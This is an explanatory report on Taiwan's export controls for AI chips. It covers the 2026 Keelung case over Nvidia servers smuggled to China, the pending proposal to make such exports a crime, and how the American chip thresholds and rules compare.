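| Controlled lithography machine to any firm in mainland China | Crime | Five years in prison and a NT$3 million fine |
| Controlled computer to Iran | Crime | Five years in prison and a NT$3 million fine |
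| AI server that happens to be on the control list, to any firm in China | Administrative violation | NT$3 million fine, and suspension or loss of registration |
| Any AI server to Huawei | Administrative violation | NT$3 million fine, and suspension or loss of registration |
| Uncontrolled AI server to an unlisted Chinese firm, with no warning signs | Legal | None |
| Foreign AI server passing through a Taiwanese port on its way to China | Legal | None |

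The last row follows from the rules on transit. Goods that merely pass through a Taiwanese port, or wait there in a bonded warehouse, need permission only if they are SHTC bound for a restricted area, and China isn't a restricted area for AI servers.

An ordinary trade ban would not have made these exports a crime. Article 5 of the Act allows the cabinet to prohibit trade with a particular country for national security reasons, if the legislature is asked within a month to ratify the ban. But breaking such a ban is only an administrative violation under Article 28. To make exporting AI chips to China a crime under the existing Act, the ministry has to put the chips on the control list and make China a restricted area for them.

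Lying to the trade agency is also only an administrative violation under the Foreign Trade Act. An exporter who obtains a permit by fraud can be fined up to NT$3 million under Articles 17 and 28. Prosecutors turned to the crime of falsifying documents, which is in Taiwan's general Criminal Code. That crime covers false export papers whether or not the goods needed a permit.

The case therefore depended on the paperwork. An exporter who openly declared a shipment of uncontrolled AI servers to an unlisted company in Shenzhen would have committed no crime in Taiwan. American rules made such a sale hard to arrange, because Nvidia and the server makers could lose access to American technology or face prosecution in the United States if they knowingly supplied it. Smugglers therefore had a strong reason to lie about the buyer or the destination, and Taiwanese prosecutors could charge them for the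 lie.

The charge is harder to prove when the papers are partly true. If a real company in Japan buys the servers and then sends them to Hong Kong, the customs form correctly names the Japanese buyer. Prosecutors would have to show that another entry, such as the declared end user, was false and that the exporter knew it when the servers left Taiwan.

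## How did AI servers move from Taiwan to China?

In May 2026 prosecutors in Keelung had three men detained on suspicion of smuggling AI servers. By 24 August they had charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia and two employees of the server maker Super Micro, and had traced 74 servers to customers in China. Two of the nine have confessed. The case was still undecided in mid-November, so most of what the public knows comes from the prosecutors.

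### The detentions in May

On 20 May, coast guard investigators working for the prosecutors searched 12 places, including the homes and offices of three men surnamed You, Wang and Chen. They seized 50 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, along with phones, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. The next day a court ordered the men detained. It found reason to suspect them of forgery, a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and thought they might flee, tamper with evidence or collude with witnesses.

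Prosecutors alleged that the men had bought dozens of Super Micro servers in Taiwan to ship by sea to Hong Kong. The export declaration gave a false name for the goods and listed a country in Northeast Asia as their destination. The real buyers allegedly came from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. More than ten servers, worth about NT$10 million (US$312,500) each, had already reached Hong Kong through a third place, and investigators didn't yet know whether they had gone on to the mainland.

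The Northeast Asian country was apparently Japan. The Taipei Times named it as the alleged stopover in June and noted that the prosecutors' press release had not named it.

In August, prosecutors said that 56 servers were stopped in Taiwan and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. This count is better than the early ones, which don't quite agree, because it reflects three more months of investigation. *Taiwan probes alleged attempt to smuggle Nvidia chips to China*, in The Standard, cites a spokesman for the prosecutors who said that some of the roughly 50 servers had cleared customs and left the island. Focus Taiwan reported that investigators had seized 50 servers in Taiwan, in addition to the ones that had already left, which is closer to the August count.

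The Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that the suspected offences included forgery under Taiwan's Criminal Code. The prosecutors stressed that the men "fully knew" how strictly the United States regulates these servers, which would explain why someone might lie on an export form.

### From the dealers to Super Micro and Nvidia

On 29 June investigators searched another 12 places, which according to now Finance's *輝達晶片伺服器銷往內地案 台灣檢方收押3人* included Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, its distributor Albatron Technology, and Chief Telecom, which runs data centres. Investigators questioned six people, one of them in hospital. The court ordered Albatron's general manager and two Super Micro employees detained, and prosecutors released two more Super Micro employees on bail of NT$100,000 and NT$50,000.

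The suspected offences now included breach of trust as well as forgery. By 2 July the authorities were investigating nine people and had held six of them, according to The Manila Times (2026).

In late July, investigators searched the home of an Nvidia employee surnamed Chang and his desk at the company's Taipei office. 王 (2026) reported in *輝達高階晶片伺服器銷中案 台灣經理等9人遭起訴* that Chang was a senior partner manager in the part of Nvidia's Taiwan branch that deals with distributors. He was soon detained on suspicion of falsifying business documents. According to Tom's Hardware, no other Nvidia employee appears to have faced legal action over diverted chips before. The prosecutors have made no accusation against the company itself.

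### What the prosecutors say happened

The August indictment concerns 130 Super Micro servers with B300 chips, a powerful Nvidia model that the United States bars from sale to China. False end-user documents stated that the servers would be installed in a rented facility in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

The buyer first had to get past the companies' own checks. Super Micro's Taiwan arm sells only to customers that its own staff and Nvidia's have approved, and someone has to inspect the site in person for orders of about eight servers or more. The customer on paper was Flying Tiger. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Chang and a Super Micro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data centre and hid that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space for the machines. Chang then reported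 that the inspection was complete, and Super Micro approved the sale, with delivery in three phases.

The prosecutors also accuse Chang of hiding that the money came from a Chinese entity (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager*).

PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), an AP story, gives the prosecutors' count of where the 130 servers went:

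- 50 went to China through Indonesia.
- 16 went directly to China.
- 8 went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then the mainland.
- 56 never left Taiwan, because customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them on their way to a company in Japan.

About two thirds of the servers that reached China went through Indonesia, which the May account didn't mention. There were 16 direct shipments, twice as many as went through Japan, the route that had brought the case to public attention. A country-wide permit rule would most obviously have applied to the direct shipments.

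The people and companies in the case had fairly distinct roles:

| Role | Who | What prosecutors allege |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared end user | Flying Tiger | It was to run all 130 servers in Taiwan but lacked the space |
| People who vouched for the end user | Chang and a Super Micro employee | They staged the site inspection, and Chang reported it as complete |
| Exporters | You, Wang and Chen | They bought servers in Taiwan and shipped some abroad with false papers |
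| Company in Japan | A firm that some of the defendants set up | It helped to pass on eight servers |
| Final buyers | Customers in China | They received 74 servers |

Some defendants also allegedly made fake websites to support the story. The nine include two people from Super Micro, one from Nvidia, and one employee each from Albatron and Chief Telecom. The three men from May are presumably among the other four.

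陳 puts the alleged profit at more than NT$680 million (roughly US$21 million), or about NT$9 million for each server that reached China. The Next Web has reported B300 servers selling in China for around US$1 million, nearly double the American price. A markup of almost US$500,000 a server would come to about US$35 million on 74 servers. The prosecutors' lower figure is plausible after subtracting freight costs and other middlemen's cuts.

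These figures also suggest that the value prosecutors gave in May, NT$10 million per server, was low. It is about 60% of the American price that The Next Web's comparison implies.

### The offences in the August indictment

The prosecutors charged eight of the nine defendants with breach of trust and forging documents. Three defendants face a further charge, which The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), an AFP story, calls embezzlement and Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) calls aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. The translations may differ because a single provision of that Act covers managers of public companies who either betray their duties or misappropriate company assets. The ninth defendant faces charges in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor.

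None of these is an export-control offence, which supports the claim that Taiwan had no criminal law against such exports. But the people involved can still go to prison. Prosecutors asked for sentences of up to five years for seven defendants, with the full five years for four of them, including Chang. Five years is also the maximum under the Foreign Trade Act.

The forgery charge was easier to bring because the end-user papers in this case stated that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Any export contradicted that statement, even a sale to a real customer in Japan, so prosecutors could show that it was false without first proving that the servers ended up in China. They still had to show who made the statement knowing it was false.

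But those papers existed only because Super Micro and Nvidia demanded them, largely to comply with American law. If the servers had come from a seller that made no such demands, there would have been no false promise to Super Micro and no staged inspection. Prosecutors could have relied only on any false statements in the customs forms. The Taiwanese case therefore depends partly on American export controls, even though Taiwanese courts can't enforce them.

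The charge of breach of trust also has a weakness. In Taiwan the offence generally requires that someone who handles another party's affairs betrays that duty, for gain or to do harm, and causes a loss. It suits an employee who deceives an employer, and the prosecutors said that the defendants knew of the companies' "rigorous internal control procedures" and had driven up their compliance costs. It fits much less well if the employer knows about the sale and approves of it, because the company is then not a victim of its staff.

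The charge also requires prosecutors to show that the company was harmed, even though it was paid for its servers. Higher compliance costs are one such harm, and lost reputation could be another.

### Replies, and the state of the case

Nvidia, one of the companies that Chang allegedly deceived, has defended Chang. It told Bloomberg that it had investigated and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". In August it had said only that it would work with the authorities to help resolve the allegations. According to Constantin, Nvidia also objected to political officials in Taiwan that there was no reason to investigate Chang. The officials answered that they were not involved in the case. A spokesman for the Keelung prosecutors said the office did not know about these contacts.

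Judging by Nvidia's statement, the trial will probably be about whether Chang honestly believed that Flying Tiger would use the data centre. If Chang visited it and did believe that, a false inspection report would be a mistake, and other people would be responsible for the deception. The statement doesn't prove Chang's innocence, since Nvidia has an obvious interest in its manager not being a smuggler. The prosecutors say Chang was the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. They asked for five years, citing a poor attitude after the alleged offence. Bloomberg could not reach Chang for comment.

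Super Micro, by contrast, described the two people as former employees and said that its own cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities had led to the arrests. Nvidia has also tightened its sales checks. The Next Web reports that the company removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved-buyer list that Flying Tiger had joined. A cut that large suggests that Nvidia had doubts about other customers too, whatever it thinks of the case against Chang.

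Two defendants confessed to all the charges and cooperated, and prosecutors asked for lighter sentences for them. Their evidence could be important because it may show who knew where the servers were going. However, a court in Taiwan can't convict on a confession alone and has to look for other evidence. In mid-November, Chang was still awaiting a verdict and faced up to five years in prison. The planned criminal rule still had no start date in December 2026 and would not apply to shipments that had already left.

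### The American cases

American prosecutors can charge the export itself. In March 2026 they announced the best-known case so far, against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen who co-founded Super Micro, and two citizens of Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (not the Nvidia manager) and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses them of conspiring to divert servers to China in violation of American export controls. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the charges.

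Fortune (2026) values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. At a Chinese price of US$1 million each, the 74 servers in the Keelung case would be worth about US$74 million, or 3% of the scheme's alleged value. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

The alleged method resembles the one in Keelung. Insiders at Super Micro allegedly sold servers to a supposed customer, which passed them on. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) describes this company as an unnamed firm in Southeast Asia. People familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that the firm was in Bangkok and important to Thailand's national AI programme, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to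 Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) presents this as a suspicion, and the public indictment does not name the firm.

The clearest connection to Taiwan is the two Taiwanese defendants. The servers were assembled in the United States, and the alleged intermediary was in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors don't need to prove that a server entered or left Taiwan, because U.S. export rules also apply when controlled goods move from one foreign country to another.

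A smaller case in Florida involved no reported stop in Taiwan. Fortune reports that prosecutors accused Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li of setting up a fake property company in Tampa as a front to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. According to the prosecutors, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. The authorities disrupted two further attempts, one to ship ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other to ship 50 of the newer H200 chips. Both the Tampa company and Flying Tiger in Taiwan allegedly posed as respectable local customers but never meant to keep the hardware.

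An executive who suspects a problem and deliberately avoids asking about it also faces more legal risk in the United States than in Taiwan. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, which criticised Nvidia's compliance, quotes official American guidance on suspicious buyers. Under that guidance, a seller who goes ahead without resolving the warning signs risks having the "knowledge" that makes the sale a violation, and ignoring damaging information can count as an aggravating factor. Taiwanese prosecutors who bring a forgery charge have to show that the defendant knew a document was false.

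### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Researchers have to infer the total from scattered evidence such as court cases, press investigations and sellers' offers, and they struggle to tell how much of the trade this evidence covers or how often two reports describe the same chips.

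If each of the 74 servers in the Keelung case held eight chips, as such machines usually do, about 590 chips reached China, or 0.4% of the middle estimate for 2024. Counting chips somewhat understates the size of the case, because a B300 is far more powerful than most of the chips on the market in 2024. Even so, either the Keelung group handled a very small part of the trade or the total has fallen sharply since 2024.

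Prices roughly indicate whether smuggling meets demand. If B300 servers sell in China for nearly twice the American price, buyers there can't get as many as they want at the normal price. Part of the premium compensates smugglers for the risk of seizure and prison, and part goes to middlemen. The premium doesn't show how large the trade is, because either a small trade or a large one that falls far short of demand could produce it.

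Customs officers in Taiwan caught 56 of the 130 servers in this order, or 43%. Smuggling cases usually become public because somebody has caught something, so the rate across all shipments, including those nobody has noticed, must be lower. The officers may also have been lucky with one large consignment.

The 2024 estimate covers chips from every country, and there does not appear to be a public estimate of Taiwan's share. That share would depend heavily on which chips were counted. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so most smuggled ones probably left the island at some point, usually in a lawful sale to somewhere else. Far fewer were probably bought for use in Taiwan and then smuggled out, as the Keelung servers were. The only firm number so far for this smaller group is the prosecutors' 74.

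## What did Taipei propose in June 2026, and where does it stand?

Taipei does not appear to have published a proposal. In June 2026, Bloomberg cited unnamed people in reporting that officials were considering controls on AI chip sales to all customers in China. The economy minister confirmed most of this on the record in October. In early December, the ministry said the measure was still under study, and there was no public draft or start date.

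### The report of 9 June

Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, in a report the Taipei Times carried, that officials wanted to restrict AI chip sales to every customer in China. They said Taiwan could then prosecute AI chip smuggling to China as a crime for the first time. The idea had come up in trade talks with the United States.

Only one of these people, who spoke anonymously in June, described which chips the rule would cover. According to this person, Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of American policy and was "likely" to control chips above a certain threshold of processing power, as Washington does. But Taipei had not decided how much of the American policy to adopt, and the two sides still had details to settle before senior officials could approve a deal. The threshold matters to exporters because it would separate AI processors from the chips in gaming computers.

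Investors still took the report seriously. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026), an updated version of the story in The Straits Times, reports that shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2% and 4.4% in early trading the next day, more than the wider market.

### What officials said in June and July

The Ministry of Economic Affairs replied on the evening of 9 June but neither confirmed nor denied the plan. It said it would keep strengthening its oversight of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). The Straits Times also quoted it as saying that Taiwan and the United States were discussing "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control".

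TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, noted that the ministry released that day's entity-list update together with its reply. This meant the government could cite a finished measure.

Two officials took questions after a cabinet meeting on 11 June. *Taiwan to Tighten Chip Exports to China?* (Lai, 2026) reports that Deputy Economy Minister Ho Chin-tsang spoke of "close consultation" with Washington on the illegal transshipment of chips. Cabinet spokesperson Lee Hui-chih promised to align Taiwan's controls with international trends. Neither said whether Taiwan would restrict sales to all of China or make such sales a crime. They talked about smuggling through other countries, and a government can step up enforcement against that without changing any law.

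Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin went further on 17 June, when Chung Chia-pin of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) questioned him in the legislature. Chung complained that Taiwan restricted only twelve types of goods for China and had no criminal penalty for sending chips there, according to 三立新聞網, a Taiwanese news site. Kung answered that Taiwan had been following the Wassenaar Arrangement. He also said the ministry had begun to amend the relevant laws and would act as soon as possible, 中央社 reported. But the national security agencies, the science council and the finance ministry would have to agree first. The finance ministry has a say partly because it runs customs.

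By 1 July Kung sounded more cautious, having earlier described a change as already under way. Chung pointed out that Taiwan controls more than ten thousand items for other restricted areas but only twelve for China. Kung replied that the international situation had changed, so the ministry would review the twelve and add more if necessary. But he said amending the law involved several ministries and needed further study, according to 中央社. Perhaps the other ministries had raised problems, or the ministry had realised that it could do most of what it wanted without the legislature.

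### What the minister confirmed in October

In a 12 October interview quoted by Tom's Hardware, Kung said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones" because of Taiwan's commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), the trade deal it signed with the United States in February. On 16 October Bloomberg reported that Kung had confirmed the plan to put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list, and that sending them to China in breach of the rules would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act.

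That confirmed the June story only in part. In the account by 自由時報, the claim that the restrictions may extend to all customers in China still comes from unnamed people. Kung gave no threshold or start date.

The Act's criminal article applies to destinations, so the ministry can't use it to make selling to Huawei a crime without also covering other buyers in China. If sending an AI server to China is to be a crime under the existing Act, as Kung said, the rule has to cover every recipient there. The minister therefore confirmed the country-wide control by implication.

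In November Chuang reported that the ministry also planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). This could widen the plan considerably, depending on what "align" means.

### A ministry notice or an act of the legislature?

The economy ministry could make the change by issuing a notice under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, or the legislature could amend the Act.

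The notice is the simpler route. The ministry would add AI chips and servers to the control list and to the twelve types of machine for which China is already a restricted area. The existing criminal penalties would then apply without a vote.

DPP legislators want an amendment as well. Chung announced on 26 June that he would propose one, at a press conference with the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group that had already held three press conferences on the subject that year, according to the news site Newtalk. On 2 November the legislature's economics committee held a public hearing on a bill from DPP members to add an Article 13-2. 公視新聞, the news service of Taiwan's public broadcaster, reports that the bill would:

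- require control of specified integrated circuits, and of key materials, components and equipment for making chips
- raise the prison terms and fines
- cover goods that reach China through a third place
- make confiscation of the illegal gains compulsory

An offender could get up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million (about US$156,000 to US$312,000), according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency that cited Taiwan's United Daily News and other local media. Sputnik is not neutral on this subject, but its account fits the outline in 公視新聞.

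The longer prison term would probably matter more than the larger fine. The current maximum fine is less than half a percent of the profit alleged in the Keelung case, and the bill's maximum would be about 1.5%. Confiscation could take much more, but Taiwanese courts can already confiscate the proceeds of a crime, so the bill's clause would probably make the most difference in cases that end without a conviction.

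Experts at the hearing disagreed about whether Taiwan needs the bill. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, said the ministry could achieve the same goal by widening its notice and adding a separate list of high-tech goods for mainland China. Other supporters of this approach argued that a notice is more flexible and leaves more room to add products.

Lin's suggested list for China would create a crime only if the ministry also made China a restricted area for everything on it, as the separate list for Russia shows.

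The notice is easy to change, so a later government could easily undo it. In 2012 the ministry used the same power to remove the criminal penalty for most exports to China. Repealing an article of the Act would require a vote in the legislature. But AI chips change every year or so, and a legislature that had to vote on each new technical definition would soon fall behind. Putting the heavier penalties in the Act and leaving the technical list to the ministry is probably sensible, and is roughly how the Act already works.

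The government's statements since October all point to a notice. Before the hearing, according to Sputnik, the International Trade Administration replied that the Foreign Trade Act already authorises it to announce the controlled goods and areas, and that it was studying a wider control on that basis. It added that it would respect the legislature's decision on the bill. The ministry's statement of 6 December again cites the Act and mentions no government bill. Kung may have meant the notice when he spoke in June of amending laws, since Taiwanese officials sometimes use that phrase loosely for changes to regulations.

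The bill could still pass, but a public hearing is an early step, and the DPP has no legislative majority, so it would need votes from an opposition that generally favours closer trade with China. If the ministry issues its notice first, opposition legislators can also say the gap has been dealt with.

### What "ban" would mean

The plan would almost certainly be a permit requirement in law, though headlines often describe it as a ban on selling AI chips to China. Article 13 forbids exporting SHTC without authorisation, so officials could still approve exports. 三立新聞網 reports that the tougher amendment Chung described in July would likewise bar anyone from sending specified chips to China "without permission", an arrangement Chung compared with the rules for protected animals. The American controls work in the same way.

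A permit rule would also expose smugglers to harsher penalties than an outright trade ban under Article 5, which carries only administrative penalties.

A permit rule can still work like a ban if officials refuse nearly every application. How often they would refuse is unknown, and nobody has said whether the new rule would include a presumption of refusal. But the ministry has promised to match American measures, so it would have little reason to approve a sale that Washington had blocked.

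If Washington has allowed a sale, an absolute ban in Taiwan would still block it, making Taiwan stricter than the United States about chips that an American company designed. Under a permit rule, Taiwanese officials could approve the sale. In practice, their decisions might largely follow the American ones, at least for Nvidia's products. The permit rule would then do little to change who may buy the chips, and its main effect would be to let Taiwan prosecute people who export them without applying for a permit.

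The rule would also cover buyers who are not under suspicion. A Taiwanese supplier would need a permit to send a powerful server to a European carmaker's office in Shanghai. A Taiwanese manufacturer would presumably also need one to send a test machine to its own factory in Kunshan. The ministry has not said whether an ordinary company in China would get the normal three-day review or the much longer one for doubtful buyers.

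### The plan beside the entity list

The wider control would apply alongside the entity list. Huawei would be subject to both, but a listed trading company in Dubai would be subject only to the list. The table compares the entity list as it now applies with what officials and unnamed sources have said about the plan.

| | Taiwan's entity list | The June 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | More than 11,480 named firms, bodies and people in many countries | All customers in China; treatment of Hong Kong and Macau unknown |
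| Goods | Probably any goods, though some accounts say only controlled ones | AI servers and advanced chips, probably above a processing-power threshold; the figure is unknown |
| Trigger | The importer or end user is on the list | A covered product is going to China |
| Exporter's duty | Check the names and get an SHTC permit | Check the product's specifications and get a permit; grounds for approval and any exemptions unknown |
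| Penalty | Usually a fine of up to NT$3 million, suspension or loss of registration; a crime only if the goods are SHTC bound for a restricted area | A crime, with up to five years in prison and a NT$3 million fine under the present Act |
| Legal status | In force | Confirmed by the minister in October 2026; no public draft or start date as of December 2026 |

The proposal would change what exporters have to check as well as the penalty. Under the entity list, the hard part is finding out who the customer really is. Under the proposal, a company selling to China would first have to determine whether its product is above the threshold, an engineering question with a definite answer once the ministry publishes the figure. A company selling to Japan or Indonesia would still have to ask where the goods were going next.

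### Still no draft in December

The most recent official statement dates from 6 December, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in the US Congress about smuggled chips. The Central News Agency (中央社) asked in effect whether Taiwan would tighten its own rules. The ministry said it was studying how to widen controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods, and was talking to the companies concerned. It did not mention a draft notice or a comment period.

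The government may still hold to what Kung said in October, although "studying" sounds weaker. It could have decided to control AI chips and still need to work out the threshold, the exemptions and what happens to orders companies have already accepted. In early November, the ministry amended the notice that sets out China's status but left China's part unchanged, evidently because the new rule was not ready or because the ministry wanted to issue it separately.

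Washington may be part of the reason. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published new draft rules on advanced chips in November, and 陳 reports that the Taiwanese ministry intends to keep discussing them with the Americans. If Taiwan's list is supposed to correspond to the American one, waiting until the American list is settled makes some sense. That could take a while, because Washington has revised its chip rules repeatedly since 2022.

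The ministry's last big revision of the control list, proposed in November 2025, took effect 86 days after the draft appeared. At the same pace, a draft published in early January 2027 would take effect around the end of March. The ministry could move faster if it treated the matter as urgent. It could also move slower, because the 2025 revision mostly followed international lists and affected far less trade than a control on AI servers might.

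## How closely would Taiwan's rule follow the American one?

Taiwan's economy ministry could issue a single notice adopting the American test for which chips count as advanced. The rest of the American rules would be harder to copy. The United States also restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and since November 2026 it has restricted sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms. Taiwan's criminal penalty depends on where the goods are going, so it covers neither kind of sale. Taiwan promised in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) to align its controls with the American ones, but as of December 2026 it has not published a threshold or a draft.

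### How Washington measures a chip

American officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

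Nvidia lists the main server version of its H100 chip at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes the chip uses a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the zeros. The American rule excludes sparsity, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion.

- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

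The other measure is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could get around the TPP limit by selling many small chips that each stay under it. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H20's silicon is the same size but has much less working circuitry, and its density is about 2.9.

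The current thresholds date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original chip controls of October 2022. None of the 2026 measures described below appears to have changed them. A data-centre chip falls into one of two control classes if it meets any row for that class:

| | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
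| Class 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Class 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Class 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Class 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| *Nvidia H100* | *15,832* | *19.4* |
| *Nvidia H20* | *2,368* | *2.9* |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the stricter class. The H20 was designed to fall below the 2,400 threshold, and does so by just over 1%. But in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China because of its fast memory and fast connections to other chips. If Taiwan copied only the published thresholds, its rule would not cover the H20.

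The American rule controls a server if any chip inside it is over the limits. It doesn't add the chips together, so a server with eight H20s is below the limits even though its combined TPP is 18,944, more than that of one H100.

The American rule controls chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Most gaming chips are below that, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. Taiwanese companies such as Asustek and Gigabyte sell gaming cards that use it, so copying the American thresholds exactly would affect some of their consumer products as well as their servers.

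### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is how Washington controls goods that were never in the United States. There are several versions, and the one for AI chips dates from October 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). For an AI server that a Taiwanese company builds around chips from TSMC, an export lawyer would work through it roughly like this:

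1. Is the product in a controlled class? A server with H100s is.
2. Did the makers use American technology? It is enough that the designers used certain American software, or that the factory relies on equipment derived from American technology. TSMC's advanced factories easily meet this test.
3. Where is the server going? In 2022 the rule covered only China and some other tightly controlled countries. It now covers the whole world, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so American law applies to the server wherever it is sold.
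4. Does this particular sale need a licence? A sale to China does. A sale to a French company in France generally doesn't.
5. Would officials grant the licence? For a server going straight from Taiwan to China, they start from a presumption of denial.

In a similar example from Compute Law Blog, TSMC uses American design software to make a chip for a Chinese customer. The sale needs an American licence even if the chip never enters the United States.

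The US Entity List works separately from the chip thresholds. It names companies and other bodies, and exporters usually need a licence to send them anything under American jurisdiction, including ordinary parts. For some listed firms, such as Huawei, special versions of the FDPR extend this to more foreign-made goods. The list matters less for an H100 going to China, since exporters need a licence for every buyer there anyway, but they are much less likely to get one for a listed buyer.

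American officials have also tried to restrict exports to unlisted subsidiaries of listed firms, which are a weak point in Taiwan's entity list too. In September 2025 they extended the American list to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but in November they suspended the change for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, the American list will cover many subsidiaries that Taiwan's does not.

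American penalties are much heavier than Taiwan's. Someone who wilfully breaks the American export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, while the maximum prison term in Taiwan is five years. American officials can also impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger. For a server worth $500,000, the civil fine could be $1 million, nearly eleven times the maximum fine in Taiwan.

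### Three American changes in 2026

In January the United States eased its licensing policy for exports of some chips to China. Officials had previously refused licences for these chips by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now review applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

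Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B300 chips in the Keelung smuggling case have a TPP of around 54,000, which is far too high to qualify.

The applicant also has to meet a long list of conditions, including these:

- The sale must not delay American customers' orders or use foundry capacity needed for them.
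- The product's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, must be no more than half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must not be military or on the Entity List, and must screen the people who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

The bureau expected about 100 extra licence applications a year as a result. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces the presumption of denial.

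The May measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirmed that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself is in another country. Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained powerful chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

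This rule had been in force since November 2023. It caused confusion because the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger set of worldwide controls that the Trump administration then declined to enforce. Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres may keep using chips they already have. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the bureau did not define that phrase.

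The November rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. American officials had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

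Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. The B300s would fit in 28 servers, fewer than half of the 74 that reached China in the Keelung case. Data centres that are networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting the chips between two buildings. Operators already over the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

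The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale. It also directly affects TSMC, because it gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip, depending on where the chip's designer is based.

The November rule is an interim final rule and took effect on 19 November. News reports sometimes call it a draft because the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

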